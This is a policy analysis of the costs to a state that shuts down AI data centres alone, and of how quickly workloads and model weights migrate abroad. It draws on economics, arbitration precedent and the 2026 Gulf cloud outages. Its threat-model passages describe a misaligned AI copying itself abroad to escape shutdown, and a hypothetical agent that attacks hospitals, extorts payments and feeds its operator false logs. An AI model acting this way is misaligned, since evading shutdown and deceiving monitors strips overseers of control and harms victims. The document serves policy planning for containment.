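# First-mover costs and workload migration when one host state acts against AI facilities

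## Why a host state might act, and why it might wait

Every AI model runs on computer chips housed in buildings on some state's territory. That state can cut the buildings' power or network links, or order their operators to stop. A government might want to do this if it came to believe that an AI system running there had become dangerous. But the same system may be running in other countries too. A state that acts alone gives up the income and services its data centres provide, and the computing it stopped may restart in another country.

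### What is inside an AI facility

An AI facility is a data centre whose chips train or run AI models. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits. It counts neighbouring buildings with one owner or operator as a single facility. The 99 sites on its list have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts for its computers alone.

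The chips sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard rack of 72 Nvidia chips that uses over 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes and about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data centre uses. Air cannot remove that much heat, so coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building release the heat. The chillers are visible in satellite images, which makes a big facility hard to hide. Electricity comes from the public grid, gas plants on the site, or both, and diesel generators usually cover outages, with 238 of them in the plans for one Anthropic site.

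Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists software, training data and model weights, along with chips, among the valuable things inside a facility.

Developers train a model by feeding it an enormous number of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the model's parts until its output improves. These strengths, called weights, are stored as numbers in a file. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, means loading the file onto chips and using it to answer a request or carry out a task. Training and inference jobs are both called workloads.

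A trained model is much easier to copy than to make. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, notes that a competitor who gets hold of the weights can serve the model "at negligible marginal cost". The competitor still needs chips. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues observe in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), a Brown University white paper, that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites that could have produced it. If a copy of the weights exists abroad, a host state that shuts a facility stops the work at that site but does not eliminate the model.

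### Host state and home state

The host state is the state where a facility is located. The home state is the state where the company that operates the facility or owns the model is based. When an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia, Malaysia is the host state and the United States is the home state. A facility can have two home states if a company from one country operates it and a company from another owns the model.

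International law recognises a host state's jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, and a home state's jurisdiction over its nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. These claims overlap, and neither guarantees control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 775 projects outside the United States, of which American operators ran about half by investment value. It argues that control depends on enforcement power, company cooperation and existing agreements between states.

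A host state's advantage is that its police can physically reach the facility, but a home state can sometimes stop a model without that access. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable 5, and by 12 June the model was offline, according to Tom's Hardware. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described alarm among politicians around the world about their countries' dependence on American AI. *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* (Hogg, 2026) said that Washington's ability to shut off AI models had become an investment risk for Canadian provinces betting on data centres.

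### What a host state can do

The least disruptive option is to order the operator to stop. The operator knows what each machine runs, so it can shut down one cluster without affecting a hospital's records on the next. Colgan and colleagues, who studied only American law, rank the ways of stopping an AI from most to least precise, and they think the realistic way to compel a shutdown is through the courts. Going to court takes time. An order also fails if the operator refuses or cannot be reached, or if the AI has compromised the operator's systems. Some governments may get more direct powers. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a proposed clause, would let British ministers direct the shutdown of a data centre in an emergency.

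Cutting a large site's network links is difficult because many private firms carry its traffic. The state has to reach all of them, since a single missed path would keep the site connected. Even after a complete cut, the chips keep computing. The AI inside can no longer serve users or send copies of itself out, but a training run that needs nothing from outside could continue.

Cutting off grid power may not shut down a data centre. On-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent cases that Colgan and colleagues cite. Combs reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026) that an October 2026 order authorised a distributor to move large customers onto their backup supplies if necessary to prevent blackouts. A host state that wants to shut down a facility therefore has to deal with the generators and their fuel as well as the substation.

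The last option is to seize the site. Officers can then switch off the generators, or the cooling, without which the chips soon overheat. Seizure also gives the state control of the hardware and any weights stored there. It is the surest method, but probably also the one foreign investors would remember longest.

All of this differs from refusing permits for new buildings, which governments do much more often. ChinaTechNews' *The battle for megawatts* (2026), an investor's case against such limits, reports that new grid connections around Dublin effectively stopped for three years, and that in July 2026 New York State paused certain environmental permits for large new data centres for up to a year. The motives were strained power grids and environmental concerns. A state that refuses a permit gives up potential business, but running chips stay on, customers keep their services, and existing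 workloads don't have to move. Moratoriums therefore provide some evidence about where companies build next, but little about what happens when a government turns off a working facility.

### One host among several

In this scenario, many copies of a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) are running in data centres in several countries. One host state is considering whether to disconnect the copies on its territory.

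Colgan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a fairly modest hypothetical case at a single site. A mid-sized firm adapts a leading model into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees, and feeds the firm false logs so that its monitoring shows nothing. If the same operation were spread across four or five countries, no single government could end it with one order. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the same point about strong AI systems in general, which run across many computers and have no single plug to pull.

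How bad the position is depends on where the copies are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) contrasts a hopeful case, in which a rogue AI has reached only a few data centres that authorities can easily find, with a grim one, in which copies run on personal computers or a network of hijacked machines. The multi-country case is closer to the hopeful one because the copies are in large buildings with known addresses, though there may be many of these buildings. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) doubts that an incident would ever call for closing just two or three data centres, because if closing one is not enough, the AI has probably spread well beyond a handful of sites.

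A host state might act because disconnecting its facilities removes, at least for a while, the part of the AI's computing power that they supply. Disconnection also gives investigators machines to examine and may persuade other hosts that the danger is real. The host also bears responsibility for what happens on its own soil. But a copy of the AI on a server in one country can attack a hospital in any other, so the safety gained by disconnection is spread across the world, while the facilities shut down are all in the host state.

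### The argument for waiting

That imbalance is the root of an argument that a host state will not, and perhaps should not, move first. It has five premises:

1. The state that acts bears the cost of acting.
2. The computing work moves to other countries.
3. So the danger hardly falls.
4. Governments foresee this, and wait.
5. An agreement among host states would remove the reason to wait.

Each of these can be true or false separately, and each needs certain facts behind it.

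Premise 1 combines two different losses. The closure cost is what a state loses by shutting its facilities, whatever other states do. It includes idle chips, lost tax revenue and discontinued services. The first-mover cost is the extra loss the state bears because others stay open, for instance when customers switch permanently to a foreign competitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would lose $10 billion if every host closed and $12 billion if it closed alone. Its first-mover cost is $2 billion. A government unwilling to lose $10 billion would not close its facilities even if every other host promised to do the same. The argument therefore requires that the first-mover cost be large enough to change the decision, and that the loss fall on the host's own treasury and citizens. A good part of it might instead fall on the foreign company that owns the chips.

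The displacement rate is the share of closed activity that reappears in other countries because of the closure, within a stated time. The time matters because a closure could have a rate of 5% after a day and 80% after a year. For premise 2 to hold, the rate has to be high before the emergency is over. That requires a copy of the weights abroad, or a way to send one, and a haven, meaning a state that stays open and receives the work. The haven also needs spare capacity, meaning chips that can take over the work without pushing out other work.

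Distance is probably not much of an obstacle to moving AI workloads abroad. Brookings describes training as far less tied to location than inference, which is sensitive to delay and so better placed near users. For ordinary text, though, the delay is small compared with the time a model takes to respond. Epoch AI's figures imply that a signal from Texas reaches Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Self-driving cars and video games may be exceptions. A training run also doesn't necessarily need one big site. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses methods that spread it over data centres in several jurisdictions.

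It also matters who moves the workloads. A company that still trusts its model will shift its customers' jobs abroad and unknowingly take the misaligned copies along, though a company convinced of the danger may not. The AI might also move itself, whatever the company believes. Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

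Premise 3 does not simply follow from premise 2. Suppose the acting state hosts 30% of the copies and 60% of those reappear abroad. The world total then falls by 12%, instead of the 30% it would have fallen with no displacement. The safety benefit of either reduction depends on how the danger varies with the number of copies. If the harm grows roughly in step with the computing power the AI commands, a 12% reduction is worthwhile. If a handful of copies can do all the damage, even a 30% reduction achieves very little, and premise 3 is true even if nothing moves abroad. The benefit also depends on whether the remaining copies rely on the closed site. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that stopping one instance stops the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or someone can interrupt them too. Any gain may also be temporary. Gruetzemacher warns that if authorities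 restore the infrastructure before they have removed the AI, the danger is likely to return to nearly its old level.

Premise 4 is true only if governments have considered closing facilities, expected to lose business for little gain in safety, and held back for that reason. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) predicts something close to this, comparing national AI rules to labour standards under globalisation, where each country fears that strictness will drive business away. But that is a theory of what governments would do, and inaction has many other possible explanations. Ministers may not believe in the danger, or they may want the tax revenue whatever their neighbours do. They may also lack the means. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI quickly.

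Premise 5 depends on what each state would do once it knew the others were acting. In an assurance game, each party prefers to act if the others act and to wait if they wait. States in that position mainly need confidence that the others will act, which a treaty could supply with a minimum-participation clause that binds no one until enough states have joined. But a state might instead prefer to stay open when the others close, because it would gain their business. An agreement that includes such states also needs inspections and penalties, or it will create new havens. The inspections may have to meet a very demanding standard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims to keep any data centre capable of training a superintelligence from evading monitoring, and sites that could only run a dangerous model are even harder to find.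 The agreement also has to exist before an emergency, since copies of an AI can spread faster than diplomats can negotiate. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes that states settle the procedures for simultaneous shutdowns in advance.

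## What a state loses by closing AI facilities

A state that closes its AI facilities bears a cost, which is the first premise of the argument for waiting. But headline investment figures exaggerate that cost, and much of the loss may fall on people outside the state. The cost also depends on how long the closure lasts and whether other host states close their facilities too.

One way to separate the closure cost from the first-mover cost is to imagine every host closing on the same day, so that no foreign competitor is left to take anyone's business. What the state loses in that case is its closure cost, and the rest is the first-mover cost:

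first-mover cost = loss from closing alone − loss if every host closes

Only the first-mover cost disappears if states agree to close together.

### The price of one idle gigawatt

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. Scaling up the paper's breakdown of a 200-megawatt campus gives about $28 billion for chips and other computing equipment and $13 billion for the building and its power supply.

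Owners recover this money over years of use, so each idle day wastes a day's share of it. Epoch AI calculates the yearly share by multiplying the purchase price by a factor that covers both the asset's limited life and the return investors require. Applying its factors to Van Nieuwerburgh's costs gives:

| Asset | Construction cost | Yearly factor | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $28 billion | 0.24 | $6.7 billion |
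| Building and power supply | $13 billion | 0.13 | $1.7 billion |
| Total | $41 billion | | $8.4 billion |

That is about $23 million a day, or $700 million a month. This excludes electricity because a closed site buys almost none. If the site was making more profit than investors require, its owners also lose the excess.

The result is sensitive to how long chips stay useful. In Epoch AI's model, which includes running costs, a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year. That rises to $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Construction estimates vary too. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia, while Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports the manufacturer's $47 billion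 estimate for the newest chips. Some of the variation arises because the estimates measure a gigawatt differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but about $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole site, including cooling. Construction costs of $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt imply a daily loss of roughly $17 million to $34 million.

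A permanent closure on opening day would lose $41 billion, minus whatever the owners could get for the chips and the building. Halfway through the chips' life, the figure would fall to about $25 billion, assuming that chips last five years and buildings twenty. Selling the chips abroad would reduce the loss, but it would also give a haven the hardware to take over the work. A government that closed the site because of a dangerous AI might well forbid the sale.

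Disconnecting the site for a week costs far less, about $160 million, or 0.4% of what the site cost to build. If engineers shut the machines down in an orderly way, the equipment can be used again afterwards.

The same facility shows how the two costs differ. Suppose the state closes it for a month. The idle equipment costs $700 million whether or not other hosts close. If customers who account for a fifth of the site's work sign contracts with a foreign host during that month, and the operator needs a year to replace them, that adds $1.7 billion. All of this is first-mover cost, since those customers would have had nowhere to go if every host had closed. If demand for computing is strong enough for the operator to refill the space within a month, the first-mover cost drops to about $140 million. So for a short closure, the first-mover cost could range from a minor addition to more than twice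 the closure cost. For a permanent closure, most of the cost is likely to be the loss of the asset itself.

### Ireland: a small host with foreign owners

Data centres used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, according to the country's statistics office, the CSO. The American share was about 5.9% in 2026, according to a broker's newsletter, Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*. Most Irish sites do ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, so national figures overstate what a state would lose by closing only its AI facilities.

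These sites contribute little to the economy directly for the amount of power they use. KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), which the Irish government commissioned, estimates that running them added €696 million directly in 2024, about 0.13% of national gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the inputs they buy). Direct operations supported 3,253 jobs and brought in €58 million in employment taxes. Counting suppliers and workers' spending raises the totals to €1.2 billion and about 8,300 jobs.

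The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's announcement, *Minister Burke publishes report on the economic value of data centres* (2026), led with much bigger numbers, over €100 billion a year and 875,000 jobs. Those totals cover activity in six sectors, including finance, health and retail, that depends on data centres in Ireland. KPMG presents them as an indication of scale, not a precise attribution. A bank whose data centre closes, for example, has a serious problem but doesn't lose all its future output.

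Much of that activity could continue with AI facilities closed. KPMG links €89 billion of the total to businesses that need a fast connection to a data centre in Ireland. But it finds that hyperscale centres, the very large sites with 88% of Irish capacity, could serve Irish customers effectively from elsewhere in the EU. Services that have to be close by, such as payments, mobile networks and emergency systems, rely on smaller sites, which typically have only small or specialised AI clusters. An order aimed at large AI installations would not affect most of these smaller sites. Cutting the power to a whole campus would be more damaging, because ordinary cloud services would also stop until operators moved them.

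Interrupted services are an exception to the idea that a state loses less when hosts act together. If only Ireland closes its AI facilities, Irish firms can still use AI from Germany or the United States, but they can't if every host closes its facilities. This component of the first-mover cost is therefore negative.

Other factors also reduce Ireland's loss. Foreign companies own most of the data centres, so the cost of idle equipment falls largely on shareholders abroad. Ireland's Department of Finance expects data centres' direct effect on employment to be relatively limited and thinks much of the capital was imported, according to the Irish Examiner's *Employment boost from data centres 'relatively limited'*. Closing sites would also free up electricity. RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reported a Friends of the Earth estimate that data-centre demand costs each household about €90 a year.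 These effects, and the loss of jobs and payroll taxes while a site is shut, don't depend on what other hosts do. But if customers never return, the jobs that go with them are a first-mover cost.

### The United States: host and home at once

American companies own many of the facilities in the United States, so the country can't shift the loss to foreign owners as easily. In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put the country's installed data-centre capacity at about 50 gigawatts, with another 36 under construction. At the rate in the table, idling ten gigawatts of AI capacity for a year would waste about $84 billion, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the GDP implied by Van Nieuwerburgh's projections.

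A halt in construction is the greater danger to the American economy. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the buildout to average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, attributes essentially all US growth in the last quarter of 2025 to AI infrastructure investment, and said in an interview with Columbia Business School that the country would basically be in recession without data centres. That probably overstates the long-run loss from a halt, because imported chips count as investment but add nothing to domestic output, and some of the workers and money would go elsewhere. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* says data centres are already crowding out housing and factories. But moving builders and capital into other work takes time, so a sudden stop could still cause a recession.

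Closures would also hurt lenders. Capital spending by the five biggest hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud networks, is on course to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026, so they increasingly rely on outside investors. Meta, for example, sold 80% of its stake in the $30 billion Hyperion campus. Debt often covers 70 to 80% of the cost of the buildings and power supply. The losses from a single closure would fall mostly on the people who financed that site, but if many sites closed, lenders would start to doubt the remaining ones.

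American users would also find it harder than Irish ones to get replacement services from abroad, because closing US facilities would leave less of the world's capacity available. Thirteen large US sites accounted for about 15% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

A state that closes AI facilities stands to lose less tax revenue than the size of the industry suggests, because many states already waive much of the tax. Virginia forgoes about $1.6 billion a year through its data-centre exemptions, according to *AI Data Center Buildout*, a note to investors from the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

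### Compensation claims by foreign investors

Foreign owners bear much of the loss from a closure unless they can recover it from the host state, which many investment treaties allow them to try to do. Quinn Emanuel counts at least 2,608 such treaties in force. They typically let an investor from one member state claim damages from another before an international tribunal, for example if the host expropriates a business or treats it arbitrarily. Lenders may also have claims. Whether anyone can sue depends on the treaties between the host and the investors' home countries.

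The closest precedent is probably Germany's 2011 decision to speed up its exit from nuclear power. The Swedish state company Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion for the early closure of two plants, and Germany settled for €1.425 billion in 2021. If a host state permanently closed a new one-gigawatt AI campus, and the owners claimed its full $41 billion cost and settled for the same fraction, the state would pay nearly $14 billion. One settlement is a weak basis for a forecast, but it shows that permanently closing working plants can cost a rich democracy more than a billion euros.

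A state that closes facilities because of a dangerous AI would have defences that might work against investors' claims. Many modern treaties make exceptions for essential security or public order, and some let the state itself judge whether the exception applies. Even without such a clause, tribunals may accept measures taken in good faith for a legitimate public purpose if they don't discriminate. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which has an interest in encouraging claims, concedes that general security rules are poor targets for them. A government is more vulnerable to claims if it closes foreign-owned sites but not domestic ones running the same model.

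The host's conduct after the emergency also matters. Ontario stopped offshore wind development, citing scientific uncertainty, and then did little to resolve that uncertainty. In *Windstream v. Canada*, a tribunal awarded the investor 25.2 million Canadian dollars, partly because the government had left the company in legal limbo. This suggests a host should investigate promptly after a disconnection and set out how a site can reopen.

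States usually pay the damages that arbitrators award against them. A study by the World Bank's arbitration centre found that states voluntarily paid or settled about 90% of damages awards whose outcome was known. Spain is a prominent exception, with at least $1.3 billion in unpaid awards over its renewable energy cuts.

Joint action wouldn't prevent these claims, since each investor could still sue each host. It might make them harder to win, because a closure that every host considered necessary looks less arbitrary. To remove the risk, an agreement would have to bar the claims or provide for shared compensation.

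### Future investment and the dispute over taxes

A company that has lost a site to a government order may build its next one elsewhere. In KPMG's scenarios for Ireland, building and running data centres would add €14 billion to the economy in the decade after 2030 if capacity did not grow, and €24 billion if it grew by 3% a year. The difference, about €1 billion a year, is comparable to what the sites' operations contribute now.

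Corporation tax may be a bigger worry for Ireland. A study by Jim Power and Gerard O'Neill, covered in the Irish Examiner's *Irish data centres 'demonised' despite their 'critical role' in ICT sector*, links data centres to the country's tax windfall from multinationals. The study also warned, according to Irish Tech News, that intellectual property could follow data centres abroad. But KPMG notes that companies can sell computer services through Ireland while delivering them from machines in other countries. Closing a facility therefore needn't drive the profits out.

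Investors have also been fairly forgiving of Irish restrictions. In December 2025, the regulator lifted its 2021 halt to new grid connections around Dublin, though with demanding conditions. KPMG still found strong interest in building there, and a survey by the grid operator suggested another 5.8 gigawatts of demand by 2040. But investors might react more strongly if a state shut down a working facility.

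In the United States, the argument about whether costs drive data centres away is mostly about tax. In August 2026 the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee proposed ending several tax breaks for new data centres and charging operators a low single-digit percentage of their gross receipts. The staff argue that demand is so strong that construction would continue and the United States would keep its lead in AI. But Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson warn in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, that such taxes could push investment overseas. They note that a 4% tax on receipts takes 40% of the net income of a company with a 10% profit margin.

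Their own modelling, though, found a small effect from a separate bill by Senator Mark Warner, which would stop many AI data centres from deducting equipment costs immediately. It estimated that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. They didn't model the receipts tax, which could do more harm, or estimate how much investment would leave the country. The Senate staff don't estimate this either, and they leave open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers.

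There is better evidence that tax affects the choice between American states. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites Gargano and Giacoletti (2025), who show that state and local subsidies meaningfully influence where companies build. But a project moved from Virginia to Ohio stays under the same federal law and in the same national market, so the effect could be much weaker between countries. Investors can also budget for a known tax rate, whereas after a closure the chance of another shutdown is hard to estimate. A host could reduce that uncertainty by publishing narrow conditions for disconnection in advance.

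If every host briefly disconnected its facilities under the same rules, investors would have little reason to avoid any particular host, and most of this loss would disappear, but if they all closed their facilities permanently, investment would end everywhere.

### A weaker say over AI afterwards

A host has influence over AI companies partly because they have expensive buildings on its soil. Quinn Emanuel observes that a host's bargaining power grows once investors have spent their money, since they can't move a campus tied to a particular power grid. A state that closes its facilities for good gives up this leverage. It can no longer inspect the machines or set conditions for running them, and companies have less reason to listen to it when they develop their next models. Other states might also retaliate. If all hosts closed their facilities together, none would lose influence relative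 to the others. A lone host that disconnected its facilities briefly would also lose little influence, provided that the companies came back, and it might gain some by showing that it was prepared to use its powers.

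## What can move to another country, and how fast

The argument for waiting depends on the assumption that when one state closes its AI facilities, the work moves to other countries. Model weights, inference, training and chips could all move, but at very different speeds, so a one-week closure would displace different things than a five-year closure. The times below are rough estimates.

| What moves | Main obstacle | Likely time |
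|---|---|---|
| Weights | Network speed | Minutes to hours, or no time if a copy is already abroad |
| Running the model | Free chips | Hours to days for work that fits on free chips, months or more for the rest |
| Training | A large free cluster | Days to weeks if the operator can clear one, otherwise a year or more |
| Hardware | Buildings and electricity | Months to ship existing chips, one to two years or more for a new site |

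### Copying the weights

Take a model whose weights consist of a trillion numbers, and suppose each takes up one byte. The file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second, the copying time is:

8,000 billion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 800 seconds

Copying a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. It takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and a little over two hours on an ordinary one-gigabit office line. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles these times. Real transfers run slower than the rated speed, but not by enough to give a government much time to act.

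A company with users on several continents probably keeps its model weights at many sites already, so often nobody would need to copy them. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic gets its computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Those suppliers' sites could all be in one country, but a host state would be unwise to assume that it holds the only copy. The most likely exception is a model still in training, whose latest weights may exist at only one site.

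### Finding chips to run the copy

The copy still needs chips to run on, and those may be busy. Suppose an operator has a million chips. One host state closes its facilities, which hold 100,000 of them. The other 900,000 are abroad and 95% busy, so the number free is:

900,000 × 0.05 = 45,000

If the closed chips were running at full capacity, at most 45% of their work could restart at once. That share depends heavily on how busy the remaining chips are. If they were 99% busy, only 9,000 would be free, but below about 89%, enough would be free to restart all the work.

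This arithmetic limits total computing but not any particular job. The operator could pause its own research on 55,000 chips and use them for customers it otherwise couldn't serve. The world's computing would still fall by 55,000 chips' worth, but the model that alarmed the host state would run as widely as before. A government that fears one misaligned model therefore can't rely on a chip shortage to contain it, unless the operator has more valuable uses for the chips.

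Several signs suggest that chips were scarce in 2026. In the prospectus it published for investors before selling shares, Anthropic calls the market for computing "intensely competitive" and warns that its cloud suppliers, which have AI products of their own, might put their own needs first. Anthropic had committed at least $542 billion to future computing and infrastructure. Justin Copie, who runs a partner firm of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), says in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) that people don't realise how scarce the capacity for running AI is. Amazon has a multiyear programme called Region Flex to spread work over more locations. According to Cloud Computing News, internal documents list power and capacity limits as factors, and one plan involved moving infrastructure away from Dublin. Amazon confirmed the programme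 but disputed some details.

This evidence shows that new capacity is hard to buy, but not how many chips sit idle at a given moment. Operators may keep some in reserve for busy hours, so the 95% remains an assumption.

Available chips also have to be of a kind the operator can use. Anthropic has software that assigns jobs among chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and says it took years of heavy investment to build. An operator without such software might find thousands of available chips abroad but be unable to run its model on them for some time.

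### Which jobs can run far away

Some jobs need an answer so quickly that distance matters. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, model when an operator could send AI work to another region to use cheaper or cleaner electricity. They add up the delays a user would experience:

total delay = user's connection to the service + (round trips × network delay per trip) + time in the queue + computing time

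A round trip here is one exchange between the service that receives the request and the distant chips. The job can move only if the total stays within what its users will accept, for which the model uses these ranges:

| Kind of job | Acceptable delay | Round trips |
|---|---|---|
| Live chat or assistant | 0.1–0.3 seconds | 1–2 |
| Standard question answering | 0.5–1.5 seconds | 1–3 |
| Agents working in the background | 5–60 seconds | 3–10 |
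| Offline batches, such as summarising documents | Minutes to hours | Variable |

Where they have no measured delay between two places, Luo and Yang assume one millisecond for every 200 kilometres plus a fixed 20 milliseconds. A data centre 10,000 kilometres away would then add 70 milliseconds per trip. Two trips would add 140 milliseconds, which is a large part of a live assistant's allowance and could exceed it. Ten trips would add 0.7 seconds, which hardly matters to a background agent. The ranges are assumed for a simulation, and many people chatting with a model would probably accept longer waits. But the order of the list is plausible, and that is bad for a host state, because an agent that works unattended for weeks, like the one in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, is among the easiest workloads to move.

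Moving a job that is already under way involves further work and expense. The chips hold a temporary record of the text the model has processed so far, and unless the operator moves that record too, the new chips have to process the text again. The operator may also have to pay network charges and copy the databases that the model searches. In Luo and Yang's simulation, overheads like these, together with legal and capacity limits, can sharply reduce the gains from moving. But the simulated operator is only trying to save on electricity or carbon. An operator whose site has just closed would accept much higher costs, because otherwise it couldn't serve the customer at all.

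### Training runs and new hardware

Training is harder to move because a large run needs a big cluster of chips that constantly exchange results. The 45,000 free chips in the example would be little help if they were scattered across thirty sites, unless the operator had already prepared to spread its training across distant data centres.

Transferring a training run is fairly easy. Engineers regularly save its state so that they lose hours of work, not months, if something breaks down. The saved file can be ten times the size of the weights because it includes the training algorithm's records, but sending ten terabytes takes only a little over two hours at 10 gigabits a second. Finding a cluster to resume the run on is the hard part. An operator with a second large cluster could clear it of other work and resume within days or weeks. Any other operator has to rent a cluster in a tight market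 or build one.

Building new data centres takes much longer. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives one to two years as typical for bringing a very large data centre into service, and four to eight years for a new transmission line. Waits for a grid connection have reached five to seven years in Northern Virginia and reportedly more than ten in the United Kingdom. The paper models a way round these queues, in which companies build where energy is plentiful and send computing work there by optical fibre. It finds that the best sites for new capacity in 2030 are in Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula. Those places would be natural candidates for replacement capacity if a major host closed its facilities for years, though the model doesn't predict how companies would respond to a closure.

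Owners could also ship the chips they already have, as Bitcoin miners did with their machines when China banned mining. AI racks are harder to rehouse because the new building needs enough power and liquid cooling. The state closing the facilities can also stop the shipment at its border, which it can't easily do with a file.

### The Gulf outages of 2026

No government is known to have closed a large group of working AI facilities. The nearest recent case came in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain during a conflict with the United States and Israel. Companies that relied on those data centres had to move their workloads at short notice. Most of the services that reporters named were websites, banking systems and apps, with little sign of large AI models among them.

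AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three availability zones that are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of each other (Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over. This design works for a fire or a power cut, but it gave much less protection against an attack on several sites at once.

On 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one of AWS's UAE zones and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that the fire department cut the power, including the generators, and that AWS had to wait for permission to restore it. Local authorities can evidently shut down a large facility quickly when they are already on site. Two of the region's three zones went offline, which disrupted more than 109 services within hours, according to Capacity's *The Gulf gamble*.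 A drone also landed near a facility in Bahrain and knocked out power in one zone there. Across the two countries, the strikes damaged buildings and power equipment, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused more damage.

Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces AWS's notices for Bahrain, which show how quickly the company's advice changed. Early on 2 March, AWS reported errors in a single zone, and it soon recommended using the region's other zones. Less than five hours after the first notice, it suggested another region for customers who needed to recover immediately. That afternoon it expected repairs to take at least a day. On 3 March it disclosed the drone strikes and advised customers to back up their data and consider moving their work to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific. By that evening it strongly recommended the move and had stopped posting public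 updates, preferring to contact affected customers directly.

Some companies moved within days. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon* reports that the ride-hailing and delivery firm Careem, the food-delivery firm Talabat, the payments companies Alaan and Hubpay and the trading app Sarwa were running again, as disrupted services shifted to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM, a business news publisher and itself a customer, moved its website to another region and restored the missing material by hand from its own computers. Reuters, as relayed in Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities*, named India and Singapore as the preferred destinations for redirected traffic. On 9 March the trade publication CIO Insider (2026) reported that big cloud companies were urgently looking for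 capacity in Mumbai, Chennai, Hyderabad and Kochi.

Others couldn't move, often because their data was stuck. In the first days, AWS's main storage service was improving for new files but couldn't reliably retrieve what customers had stored before the strikes. AWS leaves it to customers to keep backups in distant regions, and those who hadn't done so had nothing to restore. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes another obstacle: many government agencies, banks and healthcare providers are subject to data-residency rules, which require them to keep their data inside the country. They couldn't legally restart abroad even if they had a backup. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact centre were still down when Careem was back.

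By 10 March, the UAE's central bank had given banks short-term permission to move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). Semafor found no similar step elsewhere in the Gulf. The permissions lifted the UAE's legal obstacle, at least partly, in little more than a week.

Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March. By then, Amazon said, many customers were already operating from other parts of the world. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai*, quotes an internal memo from early April that described one zone in Bahrain and one in Dubai as "hard down". Amazon told its teams to shrink their own services in both regions to the minimum customers needed to migrate. Migration also requires working machines in the damaged region to read the data and send it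 out. During April a second Bahrain zone failed and the whole region went offline.

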